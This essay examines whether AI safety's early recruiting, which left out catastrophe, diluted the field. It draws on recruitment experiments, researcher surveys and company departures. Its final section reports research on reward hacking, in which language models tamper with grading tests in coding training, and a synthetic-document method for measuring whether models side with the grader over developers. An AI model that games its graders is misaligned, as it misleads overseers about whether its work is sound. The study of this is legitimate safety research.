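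One participant in the exchange did blame reticence. They listed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" among the efforts to make alignment look respectable, along with papers worded to avoid the fear that AI will kill everyone. They thought each effort had something good at its core, but that avoiding the difficult parts had backfired by making it easier for organisations to tell a false story about how much they cared about alignment. This is a better argument against reticence than the one about who joins. If a field never states the danger, it is hard to object that a project has nothing to do with it, even if every member is privately terrified.

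Researchers' tastes can have the same effect as their need for approval. A critic in another forum discussion observed that many safety researchers come from machine learning, enjoy it, and often conclude that machine learning research is the best way to make AI safe. Neel Nanda, who works at DeepMind, answered that people who only wanted enjoyable research had plenty of other places to do it. That is a fair reply to the suggestion that safety researchers don't care about extinction, but it doesn't address the milder suggestion that those who do care are biased towards the methods they like.

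Companies put stronger pressure on their staff than reviewers do. In the discussion of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a commenter recalled that many leaders, investors and early employees of the AI companies had read LessWrong and started out very concerned about safety, but their companies were now racing. The commenter argued that a leader who slows down will face pressure from investors to speed up again, lose the job, or lose to a competitor. Dai thought that markets were a definite problem and that solving it would take something like international agreements and government bans. He also wrote that alignment work inside these companies is "almost by definition" work on legible problems, though he allowed for exceptions. If this history is even roughly right, it weakens the case that concerned recruits will keep a field on course, because the founders were about as concerned as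 recruits get.

Some incentives, though, lead researchers toward the core difficulty. A post in *Eli's shortform feed* argues that taking on the biggest problems, such as AI risk, is often the easier and safer choice. It feels important, friends admire it, and because feedback is so poor, nobody ever fails completely and in public. Someone who builds a dating app soon learns whether anyone wants it, while a theorist working on how to align a superintelligence can go for years without finding out whether the theory is any good. So a frightened researcher could stay with the core difficulty because it is comfortable, just as another could leave it for that reason.

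Motive may matter more after the first project is finished. Two students under the same pressure to publish might each write a paper on training an agent to avoid breaking vases. The one who came for an interesting problem would then look for another. The one who came because of extinction would wonder whether the paper had reduced the danger, and so would have a reason to be dissatisfied with it that the other student lacks.

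There are signs of this among people who worry about catastrophe. Shah said that some of his older papers had solved the wrong problem. He had started them before he believed that simply scaling up deep learning could lead to AGI. He had been trying to solve alignment, not to make it look respectable, but had misunderstood the problem. Nanda reported that safety researchers he knew at DeepMind and elsewhere often worried aloud that their team's work was not focused enough on existential risk. He may be generous because he is describing colleagues and friends, but an indifferent researcher would have no reason to make this complaint.

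Others have gone further and changed what they do. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461*, his newsletter on AI research, that members of the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute had joined with Timaeus, a group working on alignment theory, to form a non-profit called Sequent. They believed that "alignment is not on track" and planned a portfolio of research in under-resourced areas to increase confidence that superintelligent systems would be safe. Their decision to set up a new organisation suggests that noticing the drift was easier than doing something about it.

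These cases show that concerned researchers sometimes correct their course, but not how often, or whether unconcerned colleagues in similar jobs would do so less. Testing that would mean following both groups for several years to see who moved towards core work, and none of the critics offers such a comparison. The claim that unconcerned people choose legible problems is believable but incomplete, since concerned people choose them too, under the same pressures and sometimes on purpose. Open recruitment might bring in more people who notice that something is wrong, but they would still need a funder or employer willing to let them act on it.

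Dai argued that once an obscure problem becomes legible, people who care about existential risk should consider moving on to another, and not follow "the natural institutional and personal momentum". He was addressing researchers who already feared catastrophe, and he seems to have expected that even they would find moving on hard.

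## Does a recruitment message change who joins a field?

Career pressure can explain why researchers drift towards legible problems once they are in the field. People who make the dilution argument also claim that a pitch that left out catastrophe attracted researchers who do not fear it. The 2015 letter and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" each appeared in only one version, so nobody can know who would have responded to a more alarming one. But economists have tested whether the message affects who applies for other jobs by advertising the same post differently in different places and comparing the applicants.

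### Same job, different advertisement

In 2010 the Zambian government created a new civil service post for health workers who would visit households in remote villages. Officials worried that career prospects would attract ambitious people with little attachment to their neighbours. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* by randomly dividing 48 districts into two groups. In one group, recruitment posters urged people to "gain skills and boost your career" and named more senior jobs that recruits might move on to. In the other, the posters asked "Want to serve your community?" and described preventing illness among family and neighbours. Everyone hired then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so later differences in their work should mostly reflect who had applied.

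The team interviewed 1,585 applicants. To measure how much they cared about their community, it asked whether they expected to stay there and had them choose among pictures of two circles, labelled "self" and "community", that overlapped to different degrees. Applicants who had seen the career poster had better exam results and were more ambitious. They were also slightly less community-minded on average, but if the posters had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The gap came from the weaker candidates, and there was none among those with the best exam results. The hiring panels favoured candidates with the best results, so the people they hired were equally community-minded in both groups.

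Ashraf and colleagues had predicted this pattern from the fact that capable people have better alternatives. Suppose that pay, prospects and helping the community are all measured in the same unit, and that nobody values helping at more than 40. If the post's pay and prospects are worth 70, the most capable person who will take it has an alternative worth 110 and values helping at 40. If better prospects raise the 70 to 90, the most capable applicant has an alternative worth 130 but must still value helping at 40. A less capable person with an alternative worth 80 used to need some concern for the community to apply, and now needs none. The career poster therefore brings in less caring applicants at the bottom of the range of ability but not at the top.

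The recruits from the career districts also made 29% more household visits over 18 months, about 94 extra visits each. More women in their areas gave birth at health centres, and the share of underweight children was about five percentage points lower than the 21% in the other districts, though that last estimate is less certain. Some of the difference could have arisen because recruits in the other group disliked discovering that they had joined a career ladder. But they were no more likely to quit, which makes this explanation less likely.

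A similar experiment in Uganda had a much worse result. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women to give health advice in their villages and sell goods such as soap and cooking oil. They would earn only a margin on what they sold, and existing workers made from 7,000 to 200,000 shillings a month (roughly $2 to $59). This range let Erika Deserranno vary the advertisement without changing the job or lying about it. Her thesis, *Essays in Development Economics* (Deserranno, 2015), describes giving each village a leaflet with either the minimum, the average or the maximum of these earnings.

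Advertising the highest earnings figure attracted more people but put off some of the most committed. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) concludes that women took high pay as a sign that the job did less for the community. According to *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, 40% of women shown the lowest figure thought the job was more about earning money than improving health, compared with about 47% of those shown the highest. These answers came from a separate group of women, because asking applicants about the job might have changed their decision to apply.

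In the villages where BRAC was hiring, women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply when they saw the highest figure instead of the lowest, while women who had volunteered were 36% less likely to apply. BRAC could hire only from those who applied, and the difference persisted among the women it hired. When Deserranno gave the new workers a private chance to donate to a public health charity, those recruited with the highest figure gave 55% less.

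Within two years they were also 14 percentage points more likely to have quit than those recruited with the lowest. Disappointment may be part of the reason, since most of them would never earn close to 200,000 shillings. But when Deserranno compared equally public-spirited workers, the gap in quitting shrank by 40%. The more public-spirited workers also performed better on most measures, even among those who stayed. J-PAL reports that, in response, BRAC now puts more emphasis on volunteering and less on the money.

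### Why the results differ

Higher pay does not always put off public-spirited people. In 2011 the Mexican government was hiring 350 agents to find out what poor and often violent municipalities needed from the state. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) randomly varied the advertised wage across 106 recruitment sites, offering either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher wage brought in 26% more applications. J-PAL's summary, *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, covers 2,254 applicants, who sat a three-hour exam. Those offered more money did better on an IQ test and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a measure of public service motivation, which is a very small difference. Applicants have a reason to sound public-spirited in an entrance exam, but this was true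 at both wages. The study did not measure how well the recruits performed in the job.

Dal Bó and colleagues explain the result by how ability and public spirit were related in the population. If the two are unrelated, a higher wage should lower the average motivation of applicants. But if capable people also tend to be more public-spirited, a wage high enough to attract them can raise both the ability and the motivation of applicants. An employer would need to know which is true of the population it recruits from to predict the effect of an offer.

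The Ugandan women were probably too alike for higher advertised pay to attract much more capable applicants. BRAC recruited from its own microfinance groups and required literacy, and Deserranno found no difference in education between those who applied at high and low advertised pay. She suggests that better pay might have attracted more capable people in a more varied population, as it did in Mexico.

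She puts more weight on what people knew about the job. Neither BRAC nor the position had existed in these villages before, so women used the pay as a clue to what the work was. In Zambia, recruits arriving for training named serving the community as the main benefit of the job, whichever poster they had seen. The career poster made an obviously useful job more attractive, while the leaflet with the highest pay figure made some women doubt that the job was very useful. BRAC also had less chance to correct for this. Its officers chose from two or three applicants per vacancy after a quick interview, while the Zambian panels had exam results and interviewed nearly five candidates for each place.

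Changing who applies may also fail to improve a service. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a study in Sierra Leone by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, found that community monitoring and financial incentives made a difference to public services, but reported "no good news" on recruitment.

### From health workers to researchers

AI safety in 2016 was more like the Ugandan job than the Zambian one, because most machine learning researchers had little idea what it involved. A student whose only introduction was a paper about a cleaning robot could reasonably conclude that AI safety was a branch of engineering concerned with preventing robot accidents. Recruiting without mentioning catastrophe also left out more than any of these advertisements did, since every applicant in Zambia and Uganda at least knew that the job was about health. The pitch therefore plausibly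 affected who joined the field, and the critics have a fairly strong case on this point.

The pitch is less likely to have driven away people who already feared catastrophe. The Ugandan women knew almost nothing about the job beyond the leaflet, while anyone worried about superintelligence in 2016 could read Bostrom or write to MIRI. The leaflet that gave average earnings may be a better comparison. It attracted more women who had never volunteered, but Deserranno found no significant drop in the number who had. If recruiting without mentioning catastrophe worked the same way, it lowered the share of concerned researchers but not their number. The larger loss may have been people who had never thought about extinction but would have taken it seriously if someone had raised it, and none of these experiments included a comparable group.

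Public spirit is also a poor proxy for fear of catastrophe. A researcher may be generous, turn down a better salary to work on safety, and still think that extinction by AI is science fiction. Such a person might choose to work on privacy or unfair lending decisions rather than catastrophic risk. The dilution charge would then apply to them, even though they would be an excellent recruit by the standards of the Zambian study.

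The encouraging result from Zambia depends on conditions that AI safety may not meet. Ashraf and colleagues would expect it to hold elsewhere only if everyone knows that the job does good, employers can recognise ability, and capable people could do better for themselves in another job. Leaving catastrophe out of the recruitment message weakens the first condition. On the second, a laboratory can easily tell who is good at machine learning, but Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can reliably tell who is good at the core difficulty. The third probably held when safety research meant a modest salary at a small non-profit. But if an AI company pays its safety researchers as well as everyone else, talented people give up nothing by joining, so joining is weak evidence of what they care about and the employer has to ask them.

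The findings on performance apply least to AI safety. Zambian health workers had a list of things to do, and the researchers could count household visits from receipts and weigh the children. An ambitious recruit who cared little about the village but made more visits was still doing the job the government wanted done. A researcher chooses what to work on, within limits, and can be brilliant and productive on a problem that has no bearing on the core difficulty, which counting papers would not reveal. Even in Zambia, the characteristics that Ashraf and colleagues could measure explained only 44% of the difference in visits between the two groups, so a funder should not expect to do well at picking good alignment researchers from their CVs.

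### What machine learning researchers liked to read

There is much less evidence from inside AI. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports a pilot study in which roughly 28 researchers read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. Gates and Burns chose the researchers at random from people with papers at three leading machine learning conferences in 2021. Each participant rated every piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

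The participants' favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, on how AI can change in kind as it grows. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from AI that seeks power came last, just below an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard. In written comments, participants repeatedly objected to philosophical approaches and to a focus on existential risk or fears. They wanted to see empirical evidence and hear from AI researchers.

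Gates and Burns personally thought the pieces by Carlsmith and Cotra were great, but concluded that the field needed more short technical primers and lists of problems that researchers could start on immediately, framed for a mainstream audience. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had supplied that six years earlier. One reader replied that gentler introductions might persuade more people, but that those people might then work on topics less relevant to existential safety, which is a mild version of the dilution charge.

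On LessWrong, where Gates and Burns also posted the study, a commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. The commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and continue their career as before. Another commenter thought that an article with nothing about AI risk in it could have won. These criticisms are fair because a very popular introduction that recruits nobody would neither dilute the field nor help it, and the study measured what people liked, not whether they had changed their minds.

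The runner-up, a talk by Vael Gates about interviews with around 100 AI researchers, suggests that researchers don't always dislike hearing about catastrophe. The same commenter, who had only skipped through the talk, said it dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout. Participants' average rating for how much they liked it was 5.4, compared with 5.7 for Steinhardt's. Another reader calculated that if the two were equally popular, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 29% of the time. Perhaps researchers will listen to a frank account of the danger if it takes their objections seriously.

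The participants probably knew, though, that the talk was by Gates, who was also running the survey and had not yet paid them. Gates doubted that this mattered much, because the participants seemed happy to criticise. They also saw the other authors' names, and one reader wanted to repeat the study with the names swapped to see how much of the preference came from status. Everyone went through the material in the same order, so an early piece may have affected their reactions to a later one.

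The Zambian design would suit this question well. The organisers of a safety workshop could invite a conference's authors, giving the fear of extinction as the workshop's reason to a random half and leaving it out of the invitation to the rest. They would record who came and what they believed, and check what they were working on five years later. The 2022 study had no such follow-up, so it shows that researchers find some introductions more agreeable than others, but not who would join because of them.

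### The field that kept the name

Nanotechnology is a common historical comparison. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word to mean molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build things by placing molecules precisely. The United States later set up a large National Nanotechnology Initiative, which mostly funded chemistry and materials science at very small scales and largely set aside Drexler's goal. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy on how young fields expand, Muehlhauser (2017) discusses molecular nanotechnology and cryonics under the heading "failure modes", though he lists nanotechnology among the cases he investigated less thoroughly.

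This could easily happen without anyone planning it. A chemist who had studied small particles for years could fairly call the work nanotechnology, and had good reason to once there was money for it. "AI safety" is at least as broad a term, since it can cover self-driving cars and offensive chatbots as well as global catastrophe. A funder who wants to support AI safety may not distinguish between these kinds of work.

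But the comparison with nanotechnology does not support the complaint about reticence, because Drexler was open about what he wanted to build and the field that adopted his word still pursued other goals. If a broad name and a lot of money are enough to cause this, franker recruiting in 2015 might not have prevented it in AI safety. The people who set Drexler's goal aside also had a scientific reason. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that the machines Drexler described were physically impossible. If Smalley was right, the money went to better research than Drexler had in mind, and it was no loss that a smaller share went to his original goal. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible will likewise see no loss in the broadening of AI safety.

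## Who works on AI safety now, and how many fear catastrophe?

Whether AI safety has been diluted, as nanotechnology was, depends partly on how many people work in the field, what they work on and how many of them are there because they fear catastrophe. Most of the relevant surveys asked AI researchers in general, few of whom work on safety. But safety organisations recruit from this larger group, so its opinions give some idea of who was likely to respond to a pitch that didn't mention catastrophe.

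### What AI researchers in general believe

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers for forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard. A minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

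Grace and others repeated the survey in 2024 with 1,580 researchers and published the results in 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 72% wanted the field to prioritize safety research more. Most were academics with no company affiliation.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found that few respondents named existential risk as their main worry about AI. In the summer of 2024, the University College London team emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers to a preprint archive. About 7.6% started the survey and 5.3% finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 respondents. One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories. Malicious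 use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs, while existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

These results are compatible because the questions were different. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually wipe people out, and is certain that scammers will use it this year. Asked for the probability, she honestly answers 10% and is part of Grace's majority. Asked what worries her most, she can also honestly answer "scams", and O'Donovan's team counts her under fraud.

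Both methods also bias the answer. Someone who has never thought about extinction still has to enter a number when asked for one, and zero looks overconfident. O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's questions treat researchers as having privileged access to the future and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises the framing. The open question avoids this problem, but it misses any fear that respondents rank second, and its results depend on how the coders defined the categories. Karanam, who did most of the coding, noted in an article for the research programme Responsible AI UK that a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI (4.0%). Adding those who named advanced AI, disempowerment or safety in general brings the total to 12%, though the true share is somewhat lower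 if some replies fell into more than one of these categories.

The dilution argument is about how many people work on AI because they want to prevent a catastrophe, which neither survey measured. Together, the surveys suggest that in 2024 many AI researchers would have conceded a real chance of disaster when asked, but very few would have raised it themselves. A recruiter who spoke openly about catastrophe might have found some of them receptive. Opinions could have been quite different in 2016, when most of the recruiting that avoided the subject took place.

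Other recent surveys measure even less directly how many researchers fear catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, surveyed in late 2025, thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But its examples of a catastrophic outcome included a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and a bad enough cyberattack could cause the second without threatening anyone's survival. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, but a researcher could favour that policy out of concern for jobs or elections.

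### Seven safety researchers

There is little evidence about safety researchers specifically. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety and reported safety researchers separately. About two thirds of the 111 replies came from academics, and only ten came from safety researchers. Most of those ten had been on the same Cambridge fellowship, with which Field was also affiliated.

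The safety researchers were much more worried than the rest. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57 on the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The gap was similar on whether people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. But every average Field gives for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so it looks as if only seven of the ten answered these questions. A fellowship in AI safety probably attracts people who already take the danger seriously, and seven of them cannot represent safety researchers as a whole.

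Field's results for everyone else are more useful. Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable system will have reasons to protect itself and gain resources whatever its final goal is. Russell and colleagues had described part of it in the 2015 priorities document. Ten years later, 63% of Field's respondents had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which does not match the table in the paper.) The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, one of the five problems from 2016, and 33% for the alignment problem.

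At the same time, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. This suggests that many had not thought much about the subject, though the two views don't strictly contradict each other.

Field found that the least concerned people also knew the least about these ideas, and concluded that AI safety researchers should explain them better. But the lack of concern may instead cause the lack of knowledge, since people who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. Either way, a newcomer from this group would probably lack the ideas needed to recognise the core difficulty, and a recruiter who never mentioned catastrophe would have had little reason to explain them.

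Critics of the field's closed culture see its membership quite differently. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a small community in London and the San Francisco Bay Area whose members live together, date each other and publish on their own forums. Much of the money comes from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and counts extinction by AI among its main concerns. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also Transformer's main funder. The article quotes a paper criticising research on "scheming" AI. The paper assumes that most safety researchers are motivated by genuine concern about powerful AI, and treats this concern as a source of bias because worried people may see rogue behaviour where there is none.

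Transformer's complaint that too many people in the field share the same fears and friends is almost the reverse of the dilution charge. Both could be accurate if they describe different people. The non-profits around Berkeley may be full of people who fear extinction, while a much larger number of machine learning researchers publish papers on alignment and never meet them.

The field is attracting more people. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors in AI safety, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Such popularity attracts ambitious people of every opinion, but a programme that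 turns most applicants away can choose the ones who care about catastrophe, if it wants to and can identify them.

A recent count of how many people work on each research agenda would be more informative than any of this, but good ones are hard to find. Christiano and Soares disagree about what counts as core work, so separate counts would be better than a single total because each side could apply its own standard.

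### Frightened people at AI companies

AI companies employ many safety researchers, and outsiders disagree about why those researchers are there and whether their employers mean what they say. Alexander considers the usual suspicions about the companies' warnings clearly false, including that they advertise how powerful the product is, distract from present harms, or encourage rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Part of his evidence is a 62-page record of a strategy debate that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. The record also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence almost three years before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" played it down.

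Transformer accepts that the leaders issue warnings but thinks they use them to justify building AI fast. They say that AI could be catastrophic and then present their own company as the one that will build it safely. A leader could be completely sincere in doing this, so Alexander's evidence does not rule it out.

Nanda wrote that many of the safety people he knew at DeepMind and other companies sincerely cared about existential risk, that it was one of their main motives, and that some had entered the field because the arguments convinced them. The forum critic he was answering had never denied that the concern was genuine. The critic replied that Nanda's account was compatible with the original complaint that people in the industry always resolve such concerns in a way that keeps the business going, and that those who object get weeded out.

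Two departures in 2026 support Nanda on the first point. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and said that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced posts in which he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030 or so. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press but sound frightened in private. If he is right, some of the reticence of 2016 remains inside the companies.

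Coxon, however, had spent three years working on pretraining rather than safety. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a language model, in which the model learns from enormous quantities of text. His case is good evidence that some people outside the safety teams fear extinction, and that someone with that fear can spend years making the systems more powerful. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling it absurd to race ahead at all costs once one understands the stakes.

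Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before he published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* on 11 September. Benton (2026) wrote that many of his former colleagues were "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building". By his account, many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their places if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He vouched for his former manager, Evan Hubinger, who had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made money.

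*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Nanda put the chance at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high".

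The people who resign in public or tell reporters how likely they think extinction is clearly fear catastrophe, but they are hardly typical, and nobody has counted the colleagues who kept quiet. The largest public gesture in 2026 was *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. It warns of a "real risk" that AI will advance faster than anyone can understand or control, and asks the US government to support work on ways to pace it. The statement does not mention extinction, and someone with fairly moderate worries could sign it, as they could the 2015 letter.

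If the most worried people are the most likely to resign, a company's safety team will become less concerned over time, whether or not its recruiters mentioned catastrophe. Benton's departure left Anthropic with one fewer concerned researcher, but it did not dilute the field as a whole, because he was moving to METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems.

### The pitch or the product?

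None of this establishes what share of safety researchers fear catastrophe. Even if the critics are right that the share has fallen, Krueger's account gives a reason to doubt that the recruiting pitch was responsible. He attributes the influx of researchers after 2020 to alignment methods making language models useful. He recalls that for a while, professors told students who wanted to work on alignment that it was a waste of time. Within a few years, nearly everyone accepted that there was an alignment problem, but they usually took it for granted that it was not an existential risk.

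Krueger was also surprised that so few people in AI had taken up safety out of curiosity, since it was full of the novel, fundamental problems that scientists usually love. If he is right, this counts against the dilution argument, because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly offered interesting problems, and those did not attract many people.

An invented example shows how much the later wave could matter. Suppose that by 2020 recruiters who mentioned catastrophe would have built a field of 100 people, 60 of them concerned about it, while recruiters who didn't mention it would have built one of 100 with only 40 concerned. Then 900 more people join because companies want better chatbots, and 45 of them happen to be concerned. The concerned share falls to 10.5% in the first case and 8.5% in the second, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to two, and the field is heavily diluted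 under either pitch. The first field would still have 20 more concerned people, though, and they might have had much influence by supervising the newcomers.

The two causes are also partly connected. Language models became useful partly through training on people's ratings, a method that safety researchers helped develop. Krueger did early work on reward modelling, in which a second model learns to predict the ratings. Amodei and Christiano also worked on it, and in a 2017 interview that Alexander quotes, Amodei said that the two of them were OpenAI's whole safety team so far. The preference for studying problems in existing systems therefore helped create the products that later drew in people unconcerned about catastrophe. But all three researchers took the danger seriously, so this resulted from what concerned people chose to study and does not show that reticence about catastrophe had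 brought in the wrong people.

Dates could help show whether the pitch or commercial products caused more of the dilution. If the pitch did, researchers with little interest in catastrophe should have begun to arrive soon after 2016. If products did, most of them should have arrived after 2020, to work on things that make products better. The 2016 paper allows a comparison because it presented five problems in the same tone, and their commercial value turned out to differ greatly. Learning from limited human feedback was worth far more to companies selling chatbots than stopping a simulated agent from breaking vases. Someone could count the new authors working on each problem year by year. Early growth in all five would suggest that the pitch was the main cause, and later growth confined to the lucrative ones would suggest that products were.

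MATS applications surged during the boom that followed ChatGPT, but also after hundreds of scientists had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Applicants may have been responding to either, so the surge doesn't show how many applied because they feared catastrophe.

Surveys of safety researchers would be more useful if they also asked what people believed when they joined the field. Krueger says that from 2021, and increasingly in 2022, established professors began coming to him with serious fears about extinction. A survey today would count them as concerned even if their first interest in alignment had been purely practical. Since people misremember their old opinions, records from the time would be better. Training programmes presumably have years of application forms in which people explain why they want to work on AI safety. A researcher could compare people who applied in the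 same year but first met the subject in different ways, such as through Bostrom, the cleaning robot or a job on a chatbot. But applicants tend to write what they think the selectors want to hear, so newcomers at a programme whose donors fear catastrophe would look more worried than they were.

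## Does work done for near-term reasons help with the core difficulty?

The dilution argument depends on the claim that work done for near-term reasons does little to solve the core difficulty. If such work did help, researchers' reasons for joining the field would matter much less. The standard reply is that research on present systems or near-term harms is also useful for aligning an AI more capable than its overseers.

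Stephen Casper, then at MIT, wrote the forum post *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications* (2022) in response to Paul Christiano. Christiano had warned that companies might use alignment methods to make their AI systems extremely cautious and inoffensive, and that people annoyed by such systems might turn against alignment itself. Casper agreed with the warning but wanted safety researchers to care more about near-term problems, such as those with self-driving cars, recommender systems and biased software. He thought these problems mattered in their own right and that taking them seriously would win the field allies. He also thought they held lessons for situations with higher stakes, which is the only one of these points that bears on whether near-term work helps with the core difficulty.

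He asked readers to imagine that near-term uses of AI had gone very well. Self-driving cars would have reliable ways of noticing and handling unusual situations. Recommender systems could distinguish what people truly want from what they seem to want. Countries would have laws that gave victims of discriminatory software some redress, and the bureaucracy that administered those laws could also delay the release of a more dangerous system. He found it very hard to imagine all this happening without producing tools and policies that people could adapt for the larger problem.

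One reader thought these points were broadly true but did not support the title. Some questions, such as how to detect deception by an AI, are hard to study without thinking ahead to systems that do not exist yet. Casper accepted this and explained that by "separate" he had meant "disjoint", and that he pictured two overlapping circles. That claim is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how large the overlap is, and his examples were hypothetical. The argument also assumes that the near-term work succeeds. If nobody gets recommender systems to serve what people truly want, there may be no tool to adapt.

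Reward hacking and adversarial examples make better test cases, because researchers have worked on both for about a decade, with very different results.

### From wasted bleach to broken promises

The bleach-pouring robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was a hypothetical example of reward hacking, which is now a common fault in commercial AI. Companies teach language models to program partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes code and an automatic grader runs tests on it and assigns a reward. The model can earn the reward by writing correct code, but also by tampering with the tests. A company that sells a programming assistant has a commercial reason to stop this, whatever its views on extinction.

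In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic found that training a model to cheat at programming in this way also made it misbehave more on prompts unlike those in its training. They could prevent some of this by reducing the conflict between what they rewarded and what they said they wanted, for example by telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model trained like this comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal distinct from doing the task.

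Højmark and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, call this tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one usually behave alike. If the grader rewards correct code, both write correct code. To tell them apart, researchers need a case in which the grader rewards one thing and the developers or users want another. Simply describing such a case to the model does not work well, because a capable model may recognise the test. One model, told that the users and the grader disagreed, sided with the users because it predicted that graders would reward that.

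The team therefore changed what the models believed. It trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader liked double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders insisted on single ones. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The choice of quotation marks does not affect whether a program works, so a model that changes its style to suit the grader shows whom it is trying to please. Suppose the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap of 50 percentage points measures how far the model sides with the grader. A model that followed its developers would show a gap in the opposite direction.

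In early trials, the documents described the wishes of only one authority, so the team could not tell whose wishes the model was following. For example, a model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leaders must support the law, and adopted the style. The team therefore had to use documents in which the wishes of two authorities conflicted.

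As a check, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leaders respectively. It identified the right authority for the grader's model and the leaders' model on all four sets of coding tasks. On three of the four, however, it found that the users' model slightly favoured the grader. The team thinks this model had learned its role least well, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader. Still, the result is a reason not to read much into small gaps.

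The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one long run of reinforcement learning aimed at capability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set users against leaders, or either of them against European law, the gap changed much less, so it is unlikely that the later versions had just become better at absorbing whatever they read. The rise was clear on simple programming problems but weaker or uncertain on some more realistic ones.

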